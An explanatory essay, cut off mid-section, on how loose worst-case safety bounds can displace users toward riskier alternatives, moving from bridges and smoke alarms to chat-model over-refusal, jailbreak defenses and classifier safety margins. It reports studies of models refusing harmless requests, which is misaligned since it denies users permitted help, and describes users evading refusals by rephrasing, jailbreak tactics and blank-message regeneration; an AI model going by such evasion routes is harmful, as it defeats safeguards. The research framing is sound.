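# When loose worst-case safety bounds push users toward less safe alternatives

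## What a loose safety bound is and how it can raise total risk

Engineers give each highway bridge a load rating, which limits the weight of trucks that may cross. At three concrete bridges over Shingle Creek, near Brooklyn Center in Minnesota, the ratings forced some larger trucks to detour 15 miles or more over congested roads. Earlier tests had found the ratings of many bridges of this type "overly conservative", as the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies reports in *New methods to determine safe bridge loading*. After the university's researchers studied the three bridges, the state's transportation department, MnDOT, had a more accurate way to rate them and can now issue permits more flexibly, according to MnDOT's *Updating Load Ratings for Shingle Creek Slab Span Bridges* (2022).

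A low rating protects the bridge and the people on it. It also sends heavy trucks over 15 more miles of crowded road, where they can crash into other vehicles. Public safety depends on the sum of the two risks, but the load rating reflects only the risk on the bridge.

Such a limit is based on a worst-case bound, a number that the true risk is guaranteed or assumed not to exceed. The bound is loose when it is far above the true risk. Safeguards that rest on loose bounds produce many false positives, which are harmless cases treated as harmful, such as a truck that the bridge could have carried. Some of the people affected then do what they wanted by other means. Displacement occurs when users leave a safeguarded product for another one because of the safeguard. If the other product is dangerous enough and enough people move, the safeguard raises total harm even though harm from the safeguarded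 product falls. This problem occurs in medicine, aviation and nuclear power, and more recently with AI systems that refuse requests.

### Strict rules and loose bounds

A loose safety bound overstates risk, so it blocks cases that even a strict rule would allow. Suppose an agency permits any chemical with a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in 100,000, and a chemical's true risk is 1 in 500,000. If the agency's method overstates risks tenfold, it will estimate the risk at 1 in 50,000 and reject the chemical, even though the true risk is a fifth of the limit. The agency could approve it by relaxing the limit to 1 in 10,000, but then it would also admit chemicals whose risks are estimated accurately and are up to ten times the intended limit. With a more accurate estimate, the agency could approve the safe chemical without changing the limit.

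*The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article in the magazine *Regulation* by the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser, distinguished risk assessment, which estimates a risk, from risk management, which decides what to do about it and properly considers costs and values. The article objected that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mixed the two. Its cancer assessors aimed for a "plausible upper bound" and usually gave only that figure to the officials who made the decision, though the plausible lower bound was in most cases zero. Much of the caution was therefore built into the estimate before it reached those officials, partly because cautious assumptions multiply when assessors combine them. One standard assumption was that a person stayed at the point of greatest pollution from birth to death, never leaving even for work or school.

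Fear of blame helps keep risk estimates high. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives far more weight to errors of commission, such as approving a drug that turns out to be harmful, than to errors of omission, and that wanting to avoid blame makes this imbalance worse. It is obvious whom to blame when an approved product harms someone, but usually not when someone is harmed after using an alternative instead.

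The fact that a loose bound can raise total risk does not mean that official bounds are usually loose. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace-safety agency disputed the belief in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had presented as needless regulation. They found that only four were: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and another third were still unresolved.

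Their test is hard to pass, though, because a case counted only if later evidence showed with high confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. A rule that overstated a real risk tenfold would therefore not count, and Hansen and Tickner put cases in which a regulation had raised a second risk in a separate category. The tally is good evidence against the idea that regulators mostly act on risks that don't exist. It doesn't show how often their figures are several times too high, so a claim that a particular bound is loose needs its own evidence.

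### What blocked users do

When a safeguard blocks people, they switch to another product, work around the safeguard, turn it off, or give up. A trucking firm that takes the detour at Shingle Creek has switched. It could instead work around the limit by splitting the load between two lighter trucks, or give up and leave the freight where it is.

People often disable smoke alarms that go off while they are cooking. In a 2010 poll for the National Fire Protection Association, described in its report *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, 73 percent of people whose alarm had sounded attributed it to cooking, and none to a fire. *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* followed 761 households in King County, Washington, that each received one of these two common types of alarm. After nine months, 20 percent of the ionization alarms no longer worked,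 compared with 5 percent of the photoelectric ones, most often because the battery was missing or disconnected. A smaller Alaskan study, *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes*, links the difference to false alarms. Homes with ionization alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms, and residents had disconnected 19 percent of those alarms, compared with 4 percent of the photoelectric ones, although the numbers were small (eleven alarms and two).

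The CPSC, the US consumer product safety agency, estimates that up to 20 percent of smoke alarms nationwide are disabled. How long they stay disabled also matters. In 2025 figures from ULSE, a safety standards organization, 35 percent of holiday cooks said they had at some point removed or disabled an alarm because of cooking smoke or a chirping battery, but only 7 percent of that group said they had never reactivated it.

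Switching is harder to detect because the harm occurs elsewhere. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, looked for it on American roads. Rural interstates were already the safest roads, but a national limit of 55 miles an hour, in force from 1974, removed much of drivers' reason to choose them over country roads. In 1987, forty states raised the limit to 65 on stretches of these interstates. Earlier evaluations had counted deaths on the highways whose limit changed, while Lave and Elias counted deaths per mile traveled across each state. From 1986 to 1988, this rate fell 6.15 percent in states that raised the limit and 2.62 percent in those that did not. Using two methods, they estimated that the higher limit reduced the rate by 3.4 to 5.1 percent.

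Some of that may well be due to drivers moving back to the interstates. In the states with the new limit, traffic on rural interstates grew 1.73 times as fast as traffic overall. But highway patrols also moved officers from the interstates to other duties around the same time, and the two causes can't be separated using the totals. The states that kept 55 were also not a random sample. And a 55 mph limit on a good road is more a strict rule than a loose bound. The method of counting still carries over to the other cases, because it includes harm across the whole system, even on the roads the rule pushed people onto.

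### The break-even share

How many users must switch before a stricter safeguard does more harm than good? Let *a* be the harm per use under the milder safeguard, *b* the harm per use among those who stay under the stricter one, and *c* the harm per use among those who switch, on whatever they switch to. If a share *s* of users switches, and everybody goes on using something as often as before, the average harm under the stricter safeguard is

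(1 − s)b + sc, or b + s(c − b).

Total harm rises when this is more than *a*, which happens when

s > (a − b)/(c − b).

The right-hand side is the break-even share. Its numerator is the harm avoided on each use by someone who stays, and its denominator is the extra harm from each use that moves to a less safe alternative.

Take *a* = 10, *b* = 8 and *c* = 50 harms per million uses. The break-even share is 2/42, or 4.8 percent. If 5 percent of users switch, the total comes to 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 50 = 10.1, slightly worse than before, although the maker of the product could truthfully announce that its own rate of harm had fallen by a fifth. Changing one figure at a time shows how much the answer depends on each:

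| a | b | c | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 50 | 1.2% |

The last row is where a loose bound typically falls. Nearly all the extra cases it blocks are harmless, so blocking them hardly lowers *b*, but each one gives a user a reason to leave. A strict rule with an accurate estimate is closer to the row above, where the safeguard prevents most of the harm and can lose up to one user in six without raising total harm. If the alternative is no worse than the product was under the milder safeguard (*c* no greater than *a*), switching cannot raise total harm.

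If a tenth of users give up altogether, the harm becomes (0.9 − s)b + sc, and the break-even share rises to (a − b + 0.1b)/(c − b), which is 2.8/42, or 6.7 percent. The safeguard appears to do better because the harm from a tenth of the uses has disappeared, but so has their benefit, which the formula leaves out. By this measure alone, the best safeguard would be one that made everybody stop, so the lost benefit needs to be counted separately. Where doing without is itself dangerous, as it is for a patient who needs a drug, the people who give up are also harmed, and the sum should include that harm.

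Users who work around the safeguard or turn it off can be treated the same way as those who switch, with a separate harm figure for each group. The quantity to compare with *a* − *b* is then the sum, over all groups, of each group's share times the amount by which its harm per use exceeds *b*.

A single set of averages doesn't work when some users mean to do harm. Suppose that 2 of the 10 harms per million uses are accidents among honest users and 8 are caused deliberately by wrongdoers, who make up one user in 10,000. The stricter safeguard leaves accidents at 2 and cuts deliberate harms to 6, so *b* is 8 as before. If a fifth of the honest users then switch to a product with 50% more accidents per use, accidents rise to 2.2. The total is then 8.2, still below the original 10, even though four times the break-even share of users has switched.

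Suppose instead that the honest users stay and half the wrongdoers move to an unguarded product, where they do four times the harm they can do under the stricter safeguard. Deliberate harm goes to 15 and the total to 17, although only one user in 20,000 has moved. The break-even share of wrongdoers is (8 − 6)/(24 − 6), or 11 percent. It could be far higher if the alternative gives them little uplift, meaning help beyond what they could get without the tool. A wrongdoer with such an alternative does less harm after he leaves, so driving him off reduces the total. Honest users and wrongdoers therefore need separate values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and separate counts of who left.

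### Where the idea comes from

The legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, trace the notion of "risk-risk", the comparison of one risk with another, to a book Lester Lave published in 1981. Nichols and Zeckhauser connected it to upper-bound estimates in 1986.

In one of their examples, substance A is truly twice as dangerous as substance B. Assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, so B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, and officials restrict B. If the two are competing pesticides, banning B increases the use of A, and each use that switches from B to A carries twice the risk. New products are especially vulnerable to this error because their makers must prove they are safe, while the existing products they would replace often go unassessed.

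In a second example, one chemical carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure, while another has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second chemical's upper bound is ten times higher, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first. Someone who picks the first chemical for safety therefore doubles their chance of cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser call this the "chemical A mistake". They recommend deciding by expected value, which weights each estimate by the probability that it is correct. If scientists give a 90 percent chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the upper bound and nearly twice the most likely estimate.

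Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that a society that dreads a certain kind of death can give it more weight when it decides, and gains nothing by misstating how likely the death is. This was their main answer to the objection that some disasters are so bad that one should plan for the worst. They also doubted that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate ones, but their main answer does not depend on that. They were less sure about probabilities. At several steps in a cancer assessment, nobody could judge objectively which estimate was right, so they relied on experts' subjective judgment. They also left open whether cautious assessments raise or lower total risk in practice.

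The one real case is the EPA's 1985 decision to tighten its limit on lead in gasoline, which it expected to keep 150,000 children from having potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood. Critics warned that less lead would mean more benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate was extrapolated in a straight line from workers who had breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher, while the lead estimate included only harms near current levels of exposure. Although this comparison was biased against the rule, the benefits of reducing lead still outweighed the estimated harm from benzene. Further analysis suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene too, since fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded fuel.

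The standard terms come from *Risk versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies from Harvard in which efforts to reduce one risk raised another. The target risk is the one a measure aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one the measure creates. As Rascoff and Revesz describe the scheme, it sorts outcomes by whether the countervailing risk is the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. A risk offset is the same type of risk to the same people. A risk transfer is the same type of risk to other people, as when recycling car batteries exposes a smelter's neighbors to lead. A risk substitution is a different type of risk to the same people, as when flame retardant in children's pajamas protected children from fire but raised their risk of certain cancers. In a risk transformation, both the type of risk and the people change, as on the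 Shingle Creek detour.

A common example of displacement is the ban on cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners. Consumers turned to saccharin, which was then also suspected of causing cancer. But saccharin is one of the four cases that Hansen and Tickner accept as false alarms. The example therefore shows that people switch, but its value of *c* came from the same kind of overestimate that the argument is against. A fair calculation has to use the same standard of evidence for the safeguarded product and its alternative.

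American courts took up this idea early. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v EPA*, a federal appeals court struck down a rule against asbestos, partly because the agency had not considered how toxic the likely substitutes were.

### Risk compensation is a separate effect

Displacement differs from risk compensation, an effect the economist Sam Peltzman described in 1975, though the two are easily confused. Studies of car technology implied that highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without the safety devices that US law required. *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* argued that drivers had responded to the devices by taking more risks, which cancelled the gain almost completely, and that more pedestrian deaths offset some of the lives saved inside cars. These drivers kept the safer car and drove it less carefully, whereas in displacement people switch to another product.

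In the formula, risk compensation raises *b*. If careless use raises *b* from 8 to 9 in the worked example, the break-even share drops from 4.8 to 2.4 percent, and at *b* = 10 the safeguard has no benefit left to offset any switching. Risk compensation and switching can therefore add up, but studying the first requires evidence of how people behave on the safeguarded product, while studying the second requires evidence of where people went instead.

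Few economists doubt that some compensation occurs, but they disagree about its size. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests since Peltzman have also found offsetting behavior, but that these tests used aggregate data instead of records of individual drivers. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview for *Chicago Booth Review*, Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" that he would send back to an undergraduate. He stands by the theory but has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

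### Side benefits that go uncounted

Rascoff and Revesz accept that analysts should count the side effects of safety rules, but object that they count only the bad ones. Rules can also reduce risks other than the one they target, which Rascoff and Revesz call ancillary benefits. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air. As they took effect, accidental deaths from the gas fell by half, and suicides with it rose only slightly, much less than researchers had expected from the growth in population and in the number of cars. By one estimate, this side benefit saved more lives than the cleaner air did. By another estimate, a carbon tax of $25 a ton would also reduce ordinary air pollution, a benefit worth $13 to $14 per ton. An analysis that includes the risks that a rule creates but leaves out these benefits will come out against regulation more often than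 it should.

They blame the method's history. It developed alongside cost-benefit review in the Reagan years and again after the 1994 elections, as a tool for people who wanted less regulation. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, Esty remarked that risk had become "a four-letter word" in much of the environmental community.

Graham and Wiener anticipated this complaint and argued that side benefits are rarer than side harms. In their account, organized groups press regulators to shift risks from themselves to people who have no voice in the process, but no comparable force produces accidental benefits. An official who noticed such a benefit would either seek support in return for it or remove it. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could explain only risk transfers and transformations, in which the new risk falls on different people. They add that rival groups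 usually contest a regulation, that side benefits are often impossible to remove, and that officials have little reason to spend time trying. Their reply persuasively removes a reason to expect fewer side benefits, but it does not show that side benefits are as common as side harms. They also offer no documented case of a safety rule making people more careful in general, which is one possible category of side benefit.

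The formula can account for their point. If a stricter safeguard also prevents *d* harms per use somewhere else, the break-even share becomes (a − b + d)/(c − b). If *d* is 1 per million uses, the break-even share in the worked example rises from 4.8 percent to 7.1 percent.

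## Chat models that refuse harmless requests

Chat models trained to refuse requests that could lead to harm also refuse some that could not. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 2. When asked "How do I kill a Python process?", which is how programmers ask to stop a running program, the model replied that it could not explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". A refusal like this protects nobody and gives the user a reason to try another model.

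### How over-refusal arises

Safety training pairs many harmful requests with the refusals a model should give. Violent words are more common in these requests than in ordinary ones, so a model can do well in training by refusing whenever such words appear, regardless of what the user wants. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), the makers of XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, identified this "lexical overfitting" as a primary cause. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that when developers train a model to reject more of the toxic prompts, it may also reject many more harmless ones that look similar.

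A chat model that refuses requests because they contain a suspicious word in effect treats each one as the most dangerous request that could contain that word. For most requests, this is a very loose bound on the danger.

Names of groups can trigger refusals, just as violent words can. Llama 3 refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama 3.1 refused 16 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12 percent of those that mentioned Latinos. Professional context doesn't necessarily reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organization can run on its own computers and found that prompts invoking legal authority led to more refusals.

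### How researchers measure it

XSTest, published in 2024, has 250 handwritten safe prompts, many of which use an alarming word in a harmless sense, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 benign prompts that seem toxic, in ten categories, and a smaller set of harmful ones. Another AI model usually grades the responses. The OR-Bench grader, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also uses, sorts them into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, so a polite evasion counts as a refusal.

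These tests no longer separate the newest models well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and reports that the classic over-refusal sets are "close to saturated", meaning they have little over-refusal left to detect. Most of the detailed figures below come from older and smaller models.

### An audit of 21 models

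In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, with more than 7.1 million answers. Two language models from different developers classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. Al Hasan and Biswas then calculated the share of harmless prompts each model refused and the share of harmful prompts it answered unsafely.

On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas put the range of over-refusal at 0.26 to 40.70 percent, though their full results include a few lower rates, such as 0.04 percent for Mistral-7B. Some of the models were:

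| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.38% | 1.76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, which is practically zero. Airavata refused the most harmless prompts by far and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen-2.5-7B and was no better at refusing harmful ones. A better-trained model of similar size could therefore provide the same protection without much of this over-refusal. In the break-even formula, such refusals barely lower *b*, the harm per use among users who stay.

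The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model, Airavata. Across the other 20 models, the correlation is about −0.40, so those that refused more harmless prompts tended to answer fewer harmful ones. With all 21 models, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.46 to 0.41. The measurements of harmful answers are also noisy, which pulls any correlation toward zero. The two judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less about harmful compliance (0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a set of hate-speech prompts, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent.

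I would not conclude from this that refusing more has no effect on safety.

 The firmer result is that some models keep both rates low, so heavy over-refusal is not a necessary price of protection.

A correlation across models also can't show what happens when a developer tightens a single model. Suppose model A is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It refuses 1 percent of harmless requests and answers 2 percent of harmful ones on a mild setting, and refuses 4 percent and answers 0.5 percent on a strict one. Model B is bad at it. It refuses 10 percent of harmless requests and answers 15 percent of harmful ones on its mild setting, and refuses 40 percent and answers 5 percent on its strict one. Tightening makes both models safer, but a survey that happened to test A on its strict setting and B on its mild one would show that the model with more refusals was more dangerous.

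Comparing successive versions of Llama comes closer to testing this. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by two thirds, while harmful compliance rose by 0.16 percentage points, less than the margin of error. But Meta may have changed many other things between the two versions, so a milder setting may not be the cause of the improvement.

### Tightening a single model

In July 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared the same models with and without added safeguards. They took six open-weight models and eleven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They tested these with XSTest and with ordinary safe questions from a collection called Open Assistant. For Mistral-7B, four of the defenses had these effects:

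| Defense | Unsafe XSTest prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Ordinary questions refused | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% |
| PPL | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% |

Self-Defend makes a model examine a request before answering. On one model, it blocked nearly all unsafe requests, but it also blocked two thirds of ordinary questions and severely impaired the model's arithmetic. The effect was much milder on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut acceptance of unsafe prompts from 7.5 to 1.5 percent and raised refusals of ordinary questions from 1.6 to 4.4 percent. So tightening a single model can provide real protection, which the correlation across models would not have suggested, but the loss of usefulness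 varies enormously.

Developers can't choose a defense based on another model's results. PriorityGoal, which strengthens the safety instructions in the prompt, appears to improve safety on Mistral with little loss of usefulness. On Llama, it raised acceptance of unsafe prompts from 7.5 to 25.6 percent and reduced the share of math problems solved from 81 to 8 percent.

PPL is the closest to a purely loose safeguard. It rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. On Mistral, it rejected 43 percent of ordinary questions and reduced the acceptance of unsafe prompts by only half a percentage point. The comparison is a little unfair to PPL because XSTest's prompts are in plain English, and PPL is mainly used against attacks that contain strings of gibberish. But against plainly worded requests, it would drive users away for almost no safety benefit.

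Extra safety training can have a similar effect to an added filter. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that after standard safety fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered only 30 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, although the original models had answered most of them. After a different method, which trains the model to take on a "helpful yet safe role", it fully answered 54 percent. On one of the other models tested, the two methods had about the same results.

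### How users react

Over-refusal raises total harm only if users leave for something less safe. There is good evidence that people dislike refusals, some that refusals lead them to end conversations, and very little about what they use instead.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran an experiment with 480 Americans. Each put two questions to each of four chatbots, which makes 3,840 ratings in all. The researchers supplied the questions and a motive for each one. A participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, or as someone looking for material to offend people. Half the participants got full answers to their innocent questions and some form of refusal to their malicious ones, and the other half got the reverse. On scales from 1 to 7, the estimated averages were:

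| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Offer of a related topic | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

The motive made almost no difference to the ratings compared with the type of response. But participants were playing a role and had nothing at stake, and it is much easier to say you would not use a chatbot again than to give up one that is useful for other things.

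Votes by real users are consistent with this. In 2025, Stefan Pasch analyzed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to Kireyev's summary in *RAW* (2026), an answer won 36 percent of the time normally and 8 percent when the model refused on ethical grounds. These votes only measure which of two answers people preferred. Pasch also made no causal adjustment, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of requests that models refuse.

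People may even prefer a wrong answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 participants correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explanations helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety, but the results suggest that an unreliable competitor could attract people whom a cautious model refuses to help.

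### What chat logs show about leaving

Kireyev used two public collections of chat logs to study whether users send another message after a refusal. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants it. For example, two users sent the model Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. It refused one, who stopped there, and answered the other, who carried on. Kireyev compared many such cases, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompts.

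Thirteen of the comparisons were precise enough to use. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued, by between 2.9 percentage points (GPT-4o on risky prompts) and 17.4 points (the original GPT-4). The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment mattered a lot in some cases, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the model does. Users of Koala-13b, for example, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points of that remained after adjustment, and even those could be due to chance.

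Many of the users who stayed were trying to get around the refusal. Of their non-empty messages, 58 percent repeated or rephrased the request and another 20 percent used jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5 percent after the model had complied. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 41 percent of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message makes the model generate another response, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused to write.

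These numbers may not apply to ordinary customers, since both collections come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. The collections also cover only what happens within a conversation, so they don't show whether someone who stops writing has given up, started a new chat or opened a different product.

The nearest evidence Kireyev cites on users leaving a product altogether is a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot. About 45 percent of long-term abandonments followed a single failed exchange, and 90 percent followed three or fewer. Those failures were not safety refusals, and the figures don't include customers who had the same failures and stayed.

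None of these studies followed users to another tool, so none measured *s*, the share who switch, or *c*, the harm per use of the tool they switch to. The May audit's figures for harmful compliance on OR-Bench, taken as a rough measure of harm, show how much *c* could vary. With Llama-3.1-8B as the milder safeguard (*a* = 0.46) and Llama-3-8B as the stricter one (*b* = 0.30), the break-even share is 0.16/29.41, or about 0.5 percent, if the users who leave go to DeepSeek-R1-7B (*c* = 29.71). If they go to Qwen-2.5-7B (*c* = 0.16), no amount of switching can raise total harm.

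This calculation applies only to people who make harmful requests, but over-refusal is by definition the refusal of harmless requests. An honest programmer's switch to DeepSeek-R1-7B isn't harmful just because the model would also help a criminal. The relevant harms for honest users are ones such as worse medical advice or insecure code, which over-refusal benchmarks don't measure.

### Safe completions

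If a bare refusal drives people away, a developer can try to give them the safe part of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse depending on the user's apparent intent, and small changes in wording could change which it did. For example, o3 gave full specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance when the request used neutral technical language, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

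Training for safe completions has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, it tries out responses and receives a reward for each,

r = h × s,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a dangerous but complete answer scores *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a useful general answer scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. Helpfulness also includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the same goal, which gives the model a reason to explain and redirect even when it must refuse.

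OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior. The policy used to depend on whether a request sought advice on wrongdoing, and it now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm.

Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they were trained to give safe completions or to refuse, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Human raters who did not see OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90 percent of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained version's, and found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53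 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 is a more capable model that differs from o3 in many other ways, so only the controlled comparison isolates the effect of the training.

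Safe completions can be stricter than the safeguard they replaced. GPT-5 declined to give the ignition specifications that o3 had supplied, and suggested that a professional consult fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed pyrotechnician therefore got less help from the newer model. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign ones. Users with benign prompts, whom over-refusal affects most directly, gained the least, perhaps because the older version already answered most of their questions.

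Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that partial answers could keep more users than bare refusals. A bare refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by 2.98 points, while a partial answer lowered it by 1.21. But their partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing, whereas GPT-5 told the user what it would not provide. People might react differently when told that something is being withheld, and not telling them could leave them relying on an incomplete answer.

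*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. Studies of displacement still need to measure whether users come back. Yuan and colleagues report how raters judged the answers, but not whether ChatGPT's users stayed after receiving them.

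## Claude Fable 5's safety margin and the Hugging Face break-in

With safe completions, a user whose request looks risky gets a partial answer from the same model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, instead passes such requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had released to the public, and the company deliberately set its safeguards to catch many harmless requests about security and biology. A month later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight AI models, was investigating a break-in. Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own computers.

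### Classifiers, fallback and a wider margin

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic explained in its launch announcement that when a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. The company calls this fallback and considers it "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

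Software using Fable 5 through the API, Anthropic's interface for other programs, received a plain refusal unless its developer had turned on the fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, moving stolen data | Block |
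| High-risk dual use | Trial break-ins for a client, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

The safety margin covers mostly low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because classifiers make mistakes, blocking borderline requests means missing fewer harmful ones. The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, since a trick that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches behavior that is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

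As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier misses 10 of them and blocks 5,000 harmless requests, while with a wide margin it misses 2 and blocks 50,000. The wide margin therefore stops eight more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,625 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could still be justified if one of the eight would have helped someone attack a power grid, and if most of the 45,000 users accept the weaker model's answer.

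Tests suggest that the safeguard as a whole works. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking with fallback turned off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody tried to evade them. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short trial. But these tests don't measure the wide margin's effect separately from the rest of the safeguard, and the break-even share depends on how much harm the extra width prevents.

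### Why Anthropic did not wait

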